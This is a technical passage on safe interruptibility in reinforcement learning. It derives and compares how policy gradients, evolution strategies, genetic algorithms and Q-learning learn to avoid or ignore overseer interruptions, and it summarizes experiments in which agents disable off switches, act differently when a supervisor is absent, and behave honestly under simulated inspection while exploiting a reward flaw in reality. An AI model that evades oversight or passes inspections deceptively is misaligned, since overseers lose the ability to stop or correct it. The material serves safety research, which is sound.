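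$$p_\theta(\tau)=\rho(s_1)\prod_t \pi_\theta(x_t\mid s_t)\;M(a_t\mid s_t,x_t)\;P_S(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The gradient of the expected return is the average of the return R times the gradient of ln p_θ(τ). The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the terms with π_θ contain the parameters θ. The textbook derivation removes the environment in the same way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the transition model affects which episodes occur but drops out of the gradient because the policy's parameters don't appear in it. Here the overseer's rule drops out too, which leaves

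$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[(R-b)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(x_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

where J is the expected return with interventions included. This is exactly the average REINFORCE update when the program **records the proposed action**. In that case REINFORCE climbs the same return as an evolution strategy and has the same reasons to avoid interruptions. The delivery robot receives 0 when it proposes to run and 6 when it proposes to walk, so in the hall it learns to walk.

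The result changes if the program **records the executed action**. Take an operator whose signal replaces the action with probability κ, whatever the agent proposes. The average contribution of that step is

$$(1-\kappa)\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[(R-b)\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]+\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}}\big[(R-b)\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

The first part is correct. The second part treats the operator's action as the agent's own. If an operator makes a robot back away from a cliff and the episode still ends with an above-average reward, the robot becomes more likely to back away by itself. If the interruption takes so long that the reward is below average, the robot becomes less likely to back away, which is the opposite of what the operator wants. This error doesn't affect the updates for earlier steps, and the returns for those steps still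 include any reward lost to the interruption. The robot can therefore still learn to avoid places where interruptions happen.

A third option is to **mask the interrupted steps**, leaving their terms out of the sum but keeping the episode's total return. This doesn't make the learner indifferent to interruption. If the operator's signal doesn't depend on the proposal, an overridden proposal has no effect on the return, so its term already averages to zero. Masking then removes noise but leaves the average update unchanged, including the pressure to avoid the place where interruptions happen.

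If the overseer reacts to the proposal, masking does change the update. In a one-step episode where proposal x triggers an override with probability c(x), the masked update follows the gradient of

$$\sum_x \pi_\theta(x)\,\big(1-c(x)\big)\,\big(R(x)-b\big)$$

with b held fixed. This amounts to paying the agent the baseline b for every overridden proposal. For the robot in the hall, the baseline is an average that includes failed attempts to run, so walking still earns more than the baseline. The robot still learns to walk, but more slowly.

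Policy gradient methods do allow a correction for interruptions, because their updates are computed from individual steps. A program that records executed actions can weight each episode by the product of π(a_t | s_t)/π̇(a_t | s_t) over its steps, where π is the agent's own policy and π̇ is that policy with interruptions. On average, the update then follows the gradient of the return that the agent would get without interruptions, provided that each interruption sometimes fails. However, the weights make the updates noisier. If an interruption takes effect 99% of the time and always forces the same action, any other action at that step gets a weight of 100, and two such steps in one episode give a weight of 10,000.

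Actor-critic methods allow a less noisy repair because they replace R with a learned estimate of the return that follows each action. If that estimate comes from Virtual Sarsa's update, it leaves out the interruptions, and the policy shifts toward the actions that would be best without them. So a policy gradient method accounts for interruptions when it uses the observed return, but it can use an estimate that leaves them out instead. An evolution strategy can't be repaired this way because it receives one number per copy, and a designer can change only that number.

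### When the overseer inspects the whole policy

The derivation so far assumes that the overseer's rule M does not depend on θ. The proof in *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same kind of assumption, that rewards and transitions no longer depend on the policy once the action is given. An overseer who inspects the policy violates it. The rule becomes M_θ, its logarithm no longer drops out, and the gradient has two parts:

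$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[(R-b)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(x_t\mid s_t)\Big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[(R-b)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\ln M_\theta(a_t\mid s_t,x_t)\Big]$$

REINFORCE estimates only the first part. The second part describes how a change in the policy changes the overseer's behavior.

The missing part can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose a robot can do a job carefully for a reward of 10 or take a dangerous shortcut for 15, and its policy takes the shortcut with probability q. Before each episode an inspector examines the policy and, with probability q, stops the robot, which then earns 0. The expected return is

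$$J(q)=(1-q)(10+5q)$$

At q = 0.2, the first part of the gradient with respect to q is 5(1 − q) = +4, and the second is −(10 + 5q) = −11. The true slope is therefore −7, so the robot would get more reward by taking fewer shortcuts, but REINFORCE moves toward more of them. It compares episodes under a single policy, in which the inspector is as likely to stop the robot before a careful job as before a shortcut, and when it doesn't stop the robot, shortcuts bring more reward. Eventually the robot always plans to take the shortcut and the inspector always stops it.

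An evolution strategy compares noisy copies of a policy. A copy with q = 0.1 earns 9.45 on average and one with q = 0.3 earns 8.05, so the update moves the policy toward fewer shortcuts. This works only if the inspector examines each copy separately. If it examined only the central policy once per round and applied the verdict to all copies, the copies' scores would not reflect their own effect on the inspection, and the evolution strategy would miss the second part as well.

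Black-box search makes the robot safer in this example, but not if the inspector looks only at a test situation. Let q_T be the probability of the shortcut in the test and q_W the probability at work, so that the return is (1 − q_T)(10 + 5q_W). The policy with the highest return is careful in every test and takes the shortcut every time at work, for a return of 15. An evolution strategy gets a direct signal toward this policy. REINFORCE gets no such signal for q_T if its record contains only the actions at work, although q_T may still drift when both situations depend on the same network weights. If the program also records the policy's actions in the test and credits them with the reward earned at work, REINFORCE gets the missing signal and is also trained to pass the test deceptively, so the difference between the methods can depend on which actions are logged.

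Population-based training can favor policies that provoke fewer interruptions, even if its inner learners use ordinary policy gradients. If the inspector judges each member separately, a member whose policy provokes fewer interruptions scores higher, and the outer loop copies its network. Langlois and Everitt don't analyze population-based training, but this follows from how its two loops work.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study the general problem, without reference to interruption, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. They consider environments that respond directly to the agent's policy. For example, other drivers learn that a type of self-driving car is timid and begin to cut it off. They prove that a value-based learner can converge only to a *ratifiable* policy, under which every action it takes is the best one given how the environment responds to that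 policy. If the program records proposed actions, the inspected robot is in such an environment. Never taking the shortcut is the best policy, but it isn't ratifiable, because an inspector who trusts the robot would let a single shortcut through, and the robot would earn 15. Always planning the shortcut is ratifiable, because the inspector then always stops the robot and both actions earn 0.

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, draw a similar distinction for policies that change the rewards and transitions of their environment. They prove, under assumptions about how strongly the environment reacts, that repeated retraining converges to a *performatively stable* policy, which is optimal in the environment it creates. Such a policy can be worse than the *performatively optimal* one, which takes into account that a different policy would create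 a different environment.

*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) later proved that the full gradient in this setting contains the classical terms plus the gradients of the transition probabilities and the rewards with respect to the policy. The paper's examples are loan approval and recommendation systems, but if the theorem is applied to an overseer who inspects the policy, the transition term plays the role of the second part above. The paper also introduces a gradient method that includes the extra terms. In a simulated grid, this method reached an average value of about 18, while a method that retrains repeatedly stayed near 0. Gradient methods can therefore respond to an inspector too, if they have a differentiable model of how the inspector reacts.

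Without such a model, a learner can still compare whole policies. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the extra gradients are unknown to the learner. They estimate the full gradient by shifting the policy slightly in a random direction u and in the opposite direction, and evaluating each version in the environment that it brings about. The estimate is proportional to

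$$\frac{1}{N\delta}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\hat V(\pi+\delta u_i)-\hat V(\pi-\delta u_i)\Big)\,u_i$$

where V̂ is the measured value, δ is the size of the shift and N is the number of directions. This closely resembles an evolution strategy, except that it perturbs a table of action probabilities instead of the weights of a network. It is the nearest thing to a published confirmation that black-box comparisons capture the term that REINFORCE misses, though it concerns environments that react to a policy and not interruptions in particular.

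### What an optimum leaves open

Proposition 1 identifies the policy that black-box search is looking for, but it doesn't show that the search finds it. Langlois and Everitt prove that the value-based methods converge under conditions much like those of Orseau and Armstrong's theorem for Q-learning, though empirical Sarsa also requires that a solution exists. Langlois and Everitt give no such theorem for evolution strategies, and they note that the evolution strategy they used is a local search that can get stuck. The theory therefore gives a firmer guarantee that Q-learning will learn to ignore interruptions than that an evolution strategy will learn to respond to them in the best way.

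Chen and Huang's convergence proof for black-box comparisons assumes that the environment changes smoothly with the policy, that the agent visits every state often enough, and that a bonus for random behavior is strong relative to the environment's reaction. Under these conditions, the number of policy evaluations grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many evaluations. An inspector who stops every policy that takes the shortcut more than half of the time would violate the smoothness condition, because the environment would change abruptly at that threshold. If all the noisy copies fall on the same side of the threshold, their scores contain no information about it.

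Getting stuck doesn't necessarily prevent evasion. Let h be the probability that the delivery robot takes the hall and w the probability that it walks there instead of trying to run. Leaving out the rare attempts that the supervisor misses, its expected return is

$$J=5(1-h)+6hw$$

The best policy always enters the hall and walks there (h = w = 1). But suppose the robot has learned to use only the corridor (h = 0) and would usually run if it entered the hall. Entering the hall slightly more often lowers its return as long as w is below 5/6, and learning to walk there doesn't change its return while h is 0. A search that makes only small changes therefore leaves the robot in the corridor, outside the supervisor's view, even though complying with the supervisor would give a higher return.

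## How selection scores an episode that was cut short

An interruption affects an evolution strategy or a genetic algorithm only through the run's total score. When an operator cuts a run short, the designer has to decide how to score it. Depending on that decision, selection can favor agents that evade interruption, agents that seek it, or neither. The effect is easy to calculate in the warehouse grid, where an interruption can freeze the agent on its way to the goal.

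In the code that Leike and colleagues released for the grid, the direct route takes 8 steps and scores 50 − 8 = 42. The route that presses the button first takes 12 steps and scores 38. At the start of each episode, the program randomly sets whether the interruption cell will freeze the agent, with a 50% chance of each outcome. A frozen agent scores −100. Below, a *direct agent* always takes the short route and a *disabler* always presses the button.

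Let p be the probability of an interruption and x the score that the designer assigns to a frozen run. On average, a direct agent scores

$$(1-p)\times 42 + p\,x = 42 - p\,(42-x)$$

while a disabler always scores 38. Disabling the switch therefore pays when

$$p > \frac{4}{42-x}$$

The numerator is the 4 points lost by taking the detour. The denominator is the number of points lost to one interruption, which the designer controls through x.

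### Five scores for the same frozen run

The simplest rule counts the **full loss**, so x is −100. A direct agent then averages −29 at the grid's interruption rate of 50%. The break-even rate is 4/142, or about 2.8%, so freezing the agent in one run out of 35 is enough to make disabling worthwhile. Leike and colleagues gave their agents this reward in the original experiments, and one of the two learning methods they tried learned to press the button.

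A designer might instead stop counting reward when the interruption begins and keep the **partial return**. The interruption cell lies two to four steps from the start, so x is about −3. Scoring the episode this way removes nearly all of the penalty, but the break-even rate rises only to about 9%, because the agent still misses the 45 points it would have earned by continuing to the goal.

Partial returns can also lead selection to favor networks that get themselves interrupted. Early in training, a network that wanders around without finding the goal scores −100. If it happens to walk into the interruption cell, half of its runs end at about −3, and its average rises to about −52. A learner can also exploit a cutoff that comes at a predictable time. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated one-legged robot for moving forward and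 gave it the remaining time as an input. It learned to throw itself forward just before the time limit, when the episode would end before the fall could reduce its reward. An operator who always stepped in at the same moment would create the same incentive as their fixed time limit.

Scoring an interrupted run as **zero** penalizes interruption when uninterrupted runs earn points and rewards it when they lose points, even though zero looks neutral. In the grid, this rule gives a direct agent an average score of 21 and a break-even rate of 9.5%.

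The designer can also **drop the interrupted run** and average the others. A direct agent's remaining runs all score 42, so pressing the button gives no advantage at any interruption rate below 100%. Or the designer can **credit the missing reward**, adding the 45 points the agent would have earned to the −3 it had when it froze. Every direct run then scores 42, whether or not anyone interrupts it.

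| Rule for a frozen run | Score x | Direct agent's average at 50% | Disabling pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss | −100 | −29 | 2.8% |
| Partial return | About −3 | About 19.5 | About 9% |
| Zero | 0 | 21 | 9.5% |
| Drop the run | None | 42 | Never |
| Credit the missing reward | 42 | 42 | Never |

Dropping interrupted episodes and crediting their missing reward give the same result here, but they don't always. The hidden performance measure in the grid's code counts reward only in episodes where the coin flip did not call for an interruption. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) likewise reports scores for uninterrupted episodes when testing language-model agents on the same grid. In the notes to their code, Leike and colleagues warn that an agent could defeat such a measure if it knew the result of the coin flip in advance. It could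 take the direct route when no interruption was coming and press the button when one was. The measure ignores the episodes with button presses, so this agent gets a perfect 42. If the designer credits missing reward instead, the agent scores 42 in half of its episodes and 38 in the other half, for an average of 40, which is lower than the score of an agent that always takes the direct route.

### What ranking does to these averages

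A genetic algorithm that runs each network for one episode selects partly for luck, so the averages alone don't determine which agents it selects. The figures here are calculated, not measured in an experiment. They assume a large population, half direct agents and half disablers, with an interruption rate of 50% and the full loss for frozen runs.

After one episode each, a quarter of the population has taken the direct route without trouble and scored 42. Half has pressed the button and scored 38. The remaining quarter has frozen and scored −100. What happens next depends on how many candidates the algorithm keeps:

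- If it keeps the top 20%, all the survivors are direct agents that were lucky. The disablers disappear in a single generation.
- If it keeps the top half, the survivors are half direct agents and half disablers, as before.
- If it keeps the top 75%, only the frozen agents drop out, and two-thirds of the survivors are disablers.

The loss of 142 points affects these results only by ranking a frozen agent below the disablers, and a score of 37 would have done the same. If the algorithm keeps a fraction T of the population, the uninterrupted direct agents, a share 1 − p of all direct agents, rank first. Direct agents therefore become more common when 1 − p is larger than T and less common when it is smaller. With one episode per candidate, the break-even interruption rate is 1 − T. For example, an algorithm that keeps the top 20% favors disablers only when interruptions affect more than 80%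 of direct runs.

*The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) describes the general form of this effect. The cross-entropy method tests a sample of candidate solutions, selects a top-scoring percentage of them and draws the next sample from around those. When scores are noisy, this procedure maximizes a quantile, such as the score that a candidate exceeds in one run out of five, rather than the expected score. In the grid, that quantile is 42 for a direct agent and 38 for a disabler, even though the direct agent's mean is far lower. The paper also offers a variant that optimizes the expected score. It studies noisy evaluation and not interruption, but in the grid this variant would bring back the pressure to disable the switch.

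### Why careful evaluation can increase the pressure

Researchers usually treat luck in the scores as a defect. *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies* (2026) calls a round of selection *misranked* when the order of the noisy scores differs from the order of the true ones, and analyzes how such errors bias the update, assuming that each candidate's noise averages to zero. The noise from interruptions meets that assumption, since a direct agent's score lies 71 points above or below its mean of −29. By their means, every disabler should rank above every direct agent. Each lucky direct agent at the top is therefore a misranking, and these misrankings favor agents that leave the off switch working.

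*Analysis of Different Types of Regret in Continuous Noisy Optimization* (2016) describes two common remedies for noise. One is to enlarge the population, which leaves the percentages above unchanged. The other is to evaluate each candidate r times and average the results. This divides the variance of the noise by r, which helps the disablers by bringing the ranking closer to the order of the true means.

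Suppose the algorithm runs each candidate for five episodes and again keeps the top 20%. A single freeze lowers a direct agent's average to 13.6, well below the disablers' 38, so a direct agent outranks them only if it never freezes, which has a probability of 1/32. Such agents make up about 1.6% of the population and 8% of the survivors, and the other 92% or so of the survivors are disablers. Direct agents still make up 62.5% of the survivors when each candidate runs for two episodes, but with three episodes 69% are disablers.

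An evolution strategy that weights its noisy copies by their raw scores favors disablers even with a single episode per copy, because the size of the loss counts. When a copy that goes directly to the goal is compared with one that presses the button, the direct copy scores 4 points more half of the time, and the disabler scores 138 points more the other half. The disabler therefore scores 67 points more on average, and the luck cancels out over many copies. The break-even rate is 2.8%, however many episodes each copy runs.

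Near that rate, however, the signal is weak. If interruptions hit 5% of direct runs, the disablers' average lead is only 3.1 points, while the standard deviation of a direct agent's score is about 31. It would take around 400 such pairs of copies for the lead to be twice its standard error. Selection in an evolution strategy could therefore favor disabling the switch without any sign of it appearing in a short experiment.

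Replacing raw scores with ranks, as Salimans and colleagues did, changes the result again, because ranks reduce the influence of outliers such as frozen runs. With evenly spaced ranks and one episode per copy, direct agents and disablers have the same average rank at an interruption rate of 50%, so the update favors neither. Below 50%, it favors the direct route.

| How the optimizer uses scores | Break-even interruption rate, 1 episode each | 5 episodes each |
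|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Evenly spaced ranks | 50% | 13% |
| Keep the top 20% | 80% | 28% |
| Keep the top half | 50% | 13% |
| Keep the top 75% | 25% | 6% |

With very many episodes per candidate, all five rows approach 2.8%. Two experimenters using the same environment and reward could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether a genetic algorithm learns to avoid interruption if they keep different fractions of candidates or run different numbers of episodes per candidate. They need to report both settings with their results.

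Re-running only the best candidates may not help the disablers. Such and colleagues gave their top ten candidates 30 more episodes each before choosing the best one. In a population of 1,000 split equally between direct agents and disablers, about 250 direct agents would score 42 in the first round and fill all ten places. The extra episodes would show that their true average is about −29, but the ten would include no disablers to compare them with.

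Population-based training, by contrast, evaluates each agent repeatedly before selecting among them. With the settings Jaderberg and colleagues used for games, only one direct agent in 1,024 would complete all ten evaluation episodes without freezing. If the procedure compared all agents at once, one round of copying the top 20% over the bottom 20% would raise the share of disablers from 50% to nearly 70%.

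Selection can spread a disabler, a network that presses the button, only after random changes to the parameters have produced one. Even then, a strict cutoff with one episode per agent could easily eliminate a lone disabler from a population of direct agents, because its score of 38 would rank below every direct agent that scored 42 by luck.

### How deleting interrupted runs misleads the search

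Dropping interrupted runs worked in the grid because the coin flip came before the agent acted. If an operator steps in because of what the agent is doing, the remaining runs are no longer a fair sample.

In the worked example that Orseau and Armstrong cite, an agent chooses between an option worth 1/2 for certain and a gamble worth 1/3 on average. The gamble has a good outcome, worth 2/3, and a bad one. Equal chances of 2/3 and 0 would fit these values. A discount factor multiplies both options equally, so it does not affect the comparison, and the agent should take the certain 1/2.

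Suppose that an operator interrupts the agent whenever it reaches the bad outcome, and that the program deletes those episodes. In the episodes that remain, the gamble always ends well, so its estimated value is 2/3 and the agent switches to it. The agent then earns less than before and reaches the bad outcome more often, so the operator has to interrupt it more often.

The bias doesn't require an interruption every time. If the operator catches a fraction κ of the bad outcomes, and the chances are equal as above, the gamble's estimated value becomes

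$$\frac{\tfrac12\times\tfrac23}{1-\tfrac12\kappa}=\frac{1}{3-1.5\,\kappa}$$

This exceeds 1/2 when κ is greater than 2/3. Further training doesn't correct the error, because the deleted episodes are still missing from the data.

The original example uses estimated action values, but it also applies directly to black-box search. A candidate that always gambles averages 2/3 over the episodes left after deletion, and one that always takes the certain option averages 1/2, so a genetic algorithm with enough episodes per candidate would keep the gambler. Deleting interrupted runs is equivalent to giving each one the average score of the same candidate's other runs. This is appropriate if interruptions are random, but it gives the deleted runs far too much credit if they were interrupted because they were going badly.

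Deletion also leaves some candidates without a score, including half of the direct agents in the grid if each runs only one episode. If the program reruns these candidates until they complete an episode, it uses more computing time on them than on the disablers. If it removes them, an interrupted candidate leaves no descendants, and the designer has reintroduced a penalty for being interrupted.

### Letting the run continue in simulation

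To credit an interrupted run correctly, the designer needs to know what would have happened next. One way, proposed in *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017), is to let the agent continue in a simulation. In their design, pressing the red button disconnects the agent from its robot. The operator steers the robot to safety by remote control, while the agent receives sensor data from a virtual copy of the environment, sends its commands there and keeps collecting reward.

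Riedl and Harrison also considered adding reward to make up for an interruption, but objected that the right amount is hard to calculate and that the program must apply it to the right states. In the grid, at an interruption rate of 50%, a frozen run must score at least 34 so that the agent gains nothing by pressing the disabling button. Above 42, a direct agent scores higher on a run in which it freezes than on one in which it reaches the goal. A designer who aims for 42 can therefore fall short by up to 8 points without giving the agent a reason to press the button, but any excess rewards the agent for being interrupted.

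They tested the simulation in their own grid. This experiment did include interruptions during training, but it used a Q-learning agent, not an evolutionary method. The agent earned 10 points for each step in a blue cell and lost 1 point for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walked around the grid and pressed a button when passing it, which sent the agent away from the blue cell in a random direction. The agent could go to the button and disable it. Training lasted 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

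| Condition | Total reward per trial | Disables the button? |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Interruptions with simulation and gradual return | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions with simulation and immediate return | 9,758 | No |

In the trials with interruptions after training, the person pressed the button 50 times, and the agent lost about 86 points with each press. It lost only 22 by making the trip to disable the button, so a single press per trial would have been enough to make the trip worthwhile. A Q-learning agent learned to make the trip, which suggests that the program treated the remote control as part of the environment and not as actions to record. Otherwise, Q-learning should have been indifferent to the interruptions.

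When the operator lets go of the robot, it may be far from the blue cell, and an agent that resumes control there loses reward on the way back. The gradual return is meant to solve this problem. Riedl and Harrison make a copy of the agent that steers the real robot with a fixed policy. The original keeps learning in the simulation and takes over again only once the copy has reached a state with the highest reward the agent has ever received. Without the gradual return, the agent still left the button alone in the standard grid, but it disabled the button every time when Riedl and Harrison moved the button up by one cell and removed the penalty for steps outside the blue cell. With the gradual return, the agent did not disable the button even in the altered grid.

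The same idea would be simpler to apply to an evolution strategy or a genetic algorithm. A candidate's parameters stay fixed during an episode, so there is no learning to protect while the robot returns. The program only has to save the state at the moment of interruption, run the same policy to the end in simulation and add the two parts of the score. If training already takes place in a simulator, this requires only extra computing time. For a real robot, the simulation must also be accurate. Riedl and Harrison point out that an agent could learn to seek the button if the virtual task were easier than the real one, and they have no proof that their method works in every environment.

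The score also depends on which policy the simulation follows after the interruption. The notes in the warehouse grid's code suggest a better performance measure that adds the reward of the best possible path from the point of interruption. As a fitness score, this would overrate weak candidates. A network that enters the interruption cell but never finds the goal would get −100 when it isn't interrupted and 42 when it is, for an average of −29. A similar network that avoids the cell would get −100 every time. Selection would therefore favor networks that enter the interruption cell. If the simulation instead continues with the candidate's own policy, both networks score −100.

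Full credit can discard useful information. If an operator stops a robot because it is about to hit a colleague, the simulated run continues as if nobody had stopped it. The score will fall only if the reward function already penalizes the collision. Orseau and Armstrong assume a correct reward function, in which case nothing is lost. If the reward function is faulty, the operator's intervention may be the only sign that something went wrong, and with full credit, selection ignores it.

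### Estimating the missing reward

A learner that estimates values can fill in the missing reward without a simulation. Pardo and colleagues developed this method for time limits, which engineers often impose only to give an agent more varied experience. They distinguish an episode that truly ends, for example because a robot falls over, from one that the program cuts off while more reward was still to come. For a step with reward r that leads to state s′, the target for the value estimate is

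$$y=\begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode truly ends}\\ r+\gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a cutoff}\end{cases}$$

where v̂(s′) is the learner's current estimate of the return from s′ onward. Using one estimate to compute another in this way is called *bootstrapping*. In the warehouse grid without discounting, an agent that reaches the interruption cell has collected −3 and can expect 45 more, so the cut-off run again counts as 42.

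Pardo and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent in a small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20, and ended every episode after three steps. The agent always headed for the nearer goal when the program treated these cutoffs as true endings, but with bootstrapping it learned to head for the more valuable one, however far away it was. They also applied bootstrapping to PPO, a policy gradient algorithm that uses value estimates, and a simulated one-legged robot trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reported significant improvements from the same change, particularly for two simulated robots that often reach the time limit.

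The agent could not affect the time limits in these experiments, and it had no off switch to disable. But Pardo and colleagues say the method is valid whenever something other than the environment itself ends an episode early. That would include an operator ending the episode, as long as the program labels the ending correctly.

The estimates also have to be reliable. In the grid, the estimate of 45 for the interruption cell comes from the half of the episodes in which the agent passes through without being frozen. If the operator froze the agent there every time, the learner would never observe what follows, and the estimate could be far too high or far too low. Orseau and Armstrong require that interruptions sometimes fail for the same reason.

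A pure black-box method has no value estimate to add. A designer could train a separate estimator on the recorded states and rewards of each run and add its prediction to the total, but the method would then no longer be purely black-box.

Population-based training can more easily complete the scores of interrupted episodes, because many of its inner learners already estimate values. But if the outer loop used each member's own estimate, a member that overestimated the value of the interruption cell would get a higher score, and the outer loop would copy its network. Using a single estimate for the whole population would prevent members from inflating their own scores, but they could still gain by getting interrupted in states where the shared estimate is too high.

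## Experiments that interrupt agents during training

Few researchers have interrupted agents during training to test whether they learn to avoid interruption. Leike and colleagues did so when they introduced the warehouse grid. They trained A2C, a policy gradient method that also learns value estimates, and Rainbow, a form of Q-learning that keeps its estimates in a neural network. A2C learned to press the button that disables the interruption. Rainbow ignored the button, as Orseau and Armstrong's theorem for Q-learning would suggest, although the theorem covers only estimates stored in a table.

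### A policy gradient method and a deep Q-learner

Leike and colleagues trained each agent for one million steps with each of 20 random seeds. A2C's policy sometimes lost its randomness too early and training became unstable, so they discarded the worst-performing 25% of the runs and averaged the other 15.

If Leike and colleagues ranked the runs by reward when choosing which to discard, they were more likely to discard A2C runs that left the switch working, because an agent that ignores the button averages −29 points in this grid and one that presses it scores 38. They also plot average scores and don't report how many runs pressed the button. The experiment therefore shows that A2C can learn to disable the switch, but not how reliably it does so. The same selection would have favored Rainbow runs that pressed the button, so it can't explain why Rainbow left the button alone.

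Rainbow's result depended on a small change to its code. The program freezes the agent by replacing each move with a move up, which leaves it in the same cell. Leike and colleagues made Rainbow learn from the move up it executed instead of the move left it had proposed. Otherwise, nearly a hundred frozen moves per interrupted run would have counted as failed attempts to move left.

Rainbow normally adds up the rewards from several steps before it relies on an estimate of later rewards, but Leike and colleagues also reduced this to one step. With three steps, the agent in another grid quickly learned to avoid a hazard that made it move at random, because a three-step return includes some of the rewards from those forced moves. In the warehouse grid, three steps would probably not be enough to make the button attractive, because the return would include at most two frozen steps. Those lose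 2 points in half of the runs, while the detour to the button loses 4 points. Longer returns would include more of the freeze, and the whole-run return that an evolution strategy uses includes all of it.

Rainbow did respond to another kind of oversight. In Absent Supervisor, another of the grids, the agent can take a shortcut across a tile where it loses 30 points if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. The supervisor here punishes the agent through the reward instead of overriding its actions, so Q-learning has the same reason as any other method to behave differently under supervision.

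### A supervisor who simulates the agent

Langlois and Everitt tested an evolution strategy, UH-CMA-ES, alongside Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa and Empirical Sarsa. Of the last three, only Empirical Sarsa takes later interruptions into account. UH-CMA-ES adapts the shape of its random noise as it learns and re-evaluates candidates when their scores are too noisy to rank.

In their Simulation-Oversight task, an agent first chooses whether to do a job in simulation or in reality. The environment sends it to the other place 10% of the time, so every agent gets some experience of both. The reward has a flaw that the agent can exploit in both. In simulation, completing the job earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In reality, the same two actions earn 2 and 3. Aborting earns −3 in either place.

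Whenever the agent arrives in reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real agent to abort. This directly tests interruption that depends on how the agent would behave in simulation.

| Method | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6 |
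| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6 |
| Honest behavior, which no method learned | Reality | Complete | Complete | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 |

Langlois and Everitt trained each method 100 times, for 10 million steps per run, and it arrived at the policy in the table every time. The evolution strategy therefore learned in all 100 runs to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality.

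Q-learning exploits the flaw in simulation because doing so earns 1 instead of 0, and its update has no term for what the supervisor does with that information. An evolution strategy compares whole policies, so the supervisor's reaction shows up in the scores. Let *e* be the probability that a policy exploits the flaw in simulation. If the policy chooses reality and exploits the flaw there, its expected score is

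$$0.9\,\big[3(1-e)-3e\big]+0.1\,e = 2.7-5.3\,e$$

Noisy copies that exploit the simulation slightly less often therefore score higher on average. They lose little, since they rarely end up in the simulation, and they benefit because the supervisor lets them continue in reality.

The search could have got stuck in a local optimum. A policy that always exploits the flaw in simulation does better by choosing simulation than by choosing reality, because the supervisor would abort the real run. Once it chooses simulation, no small change to the policy raises the score above 0.6. The evolution strategy avoided this local optimum in every run, though it needed orders of magnitude more training data than the other methods.

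The other three methods started with the honest policy only because of the order in which the program broke ties between actions. They scored close to 2 at first and then got worse. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may still be preferable, because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious to the overseer. The evolution strategy's rising score looks like ordinary progress unless the developer knows that honest work can't earn more than 1.8 on average.

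In the experiment that also included REINFORCE, the agent had three options, worth 1, 0 and −1. The environment favored options that the policy made less likely, selecting option *a* with a probability proportional to exp(−3π(*a*)), where π(*a*) is the probability the policy gave it. The value-based methods gave the best option a probability of 100% and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to give the worst option a probability of 65% and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE divided its probability almost equally between the two better options and averaged −0.54, the lowest score.

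No supervisor would intervene in this way, but the scores fit the derivation for the inspected robot. In that derivation, an evolution strategy accounts for how the environment responds to a change in the policy, and REINFORCE does not.

### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt also ran the four methods in two of the older grids. They added a cell to the warehouse grid, below the interruption cell. The first interruption pushes the agent into this cell, where further interruptions hold it until the episode ends. The program therefore doesn't need to record whether it has already interrupted the agent.

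The other grid, Whisky and Gold, was designed to study self-damage. A flask of whisky lies on the direct path to gold worth 50 points. Drinking the whisky earns 5 points but makes most of the agent's later moves random. In Langlois and Everitt's smaller version, after the agent drinks, a random move replaces its own 90% of the time, and 80% of those random moves go left or down, away from the gold. They biased the moves because purely random ones do less harm in a small grid.

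| Method | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

The table records which way the trained agent was more likely to turn at its first opportunity. For these grids, the paper's main text reports 100 million training steps and 15 runs per method, but its appendix reports 10 million steps and 10 runs. According to the appendix, all runs of a method ended with the same behavior. However, the training curves show Virtual Sarsa disabling the switch more often near the end. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to its fixed learning rate and note that individual runs fluctuated between the two strategies. The result for Virtual Sarsa is therefore less clear than the table suggests.

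Methods that ignore interruptions also ignore the harm from drinking whisky. Q-learning values the position after drinking as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold, so the flask seems to add 5 points with no drawback. Leike and colleagues had found the same pattern with neural networks. Rainbow drank the whisky, but it learned to avoid the flask when they replaced its Q-learning update with Sarsa's. This comparison is cleaner than A2C against Rainbow because only the update rule differs, but they don't report how the Sarsa version behaved around the off switch.

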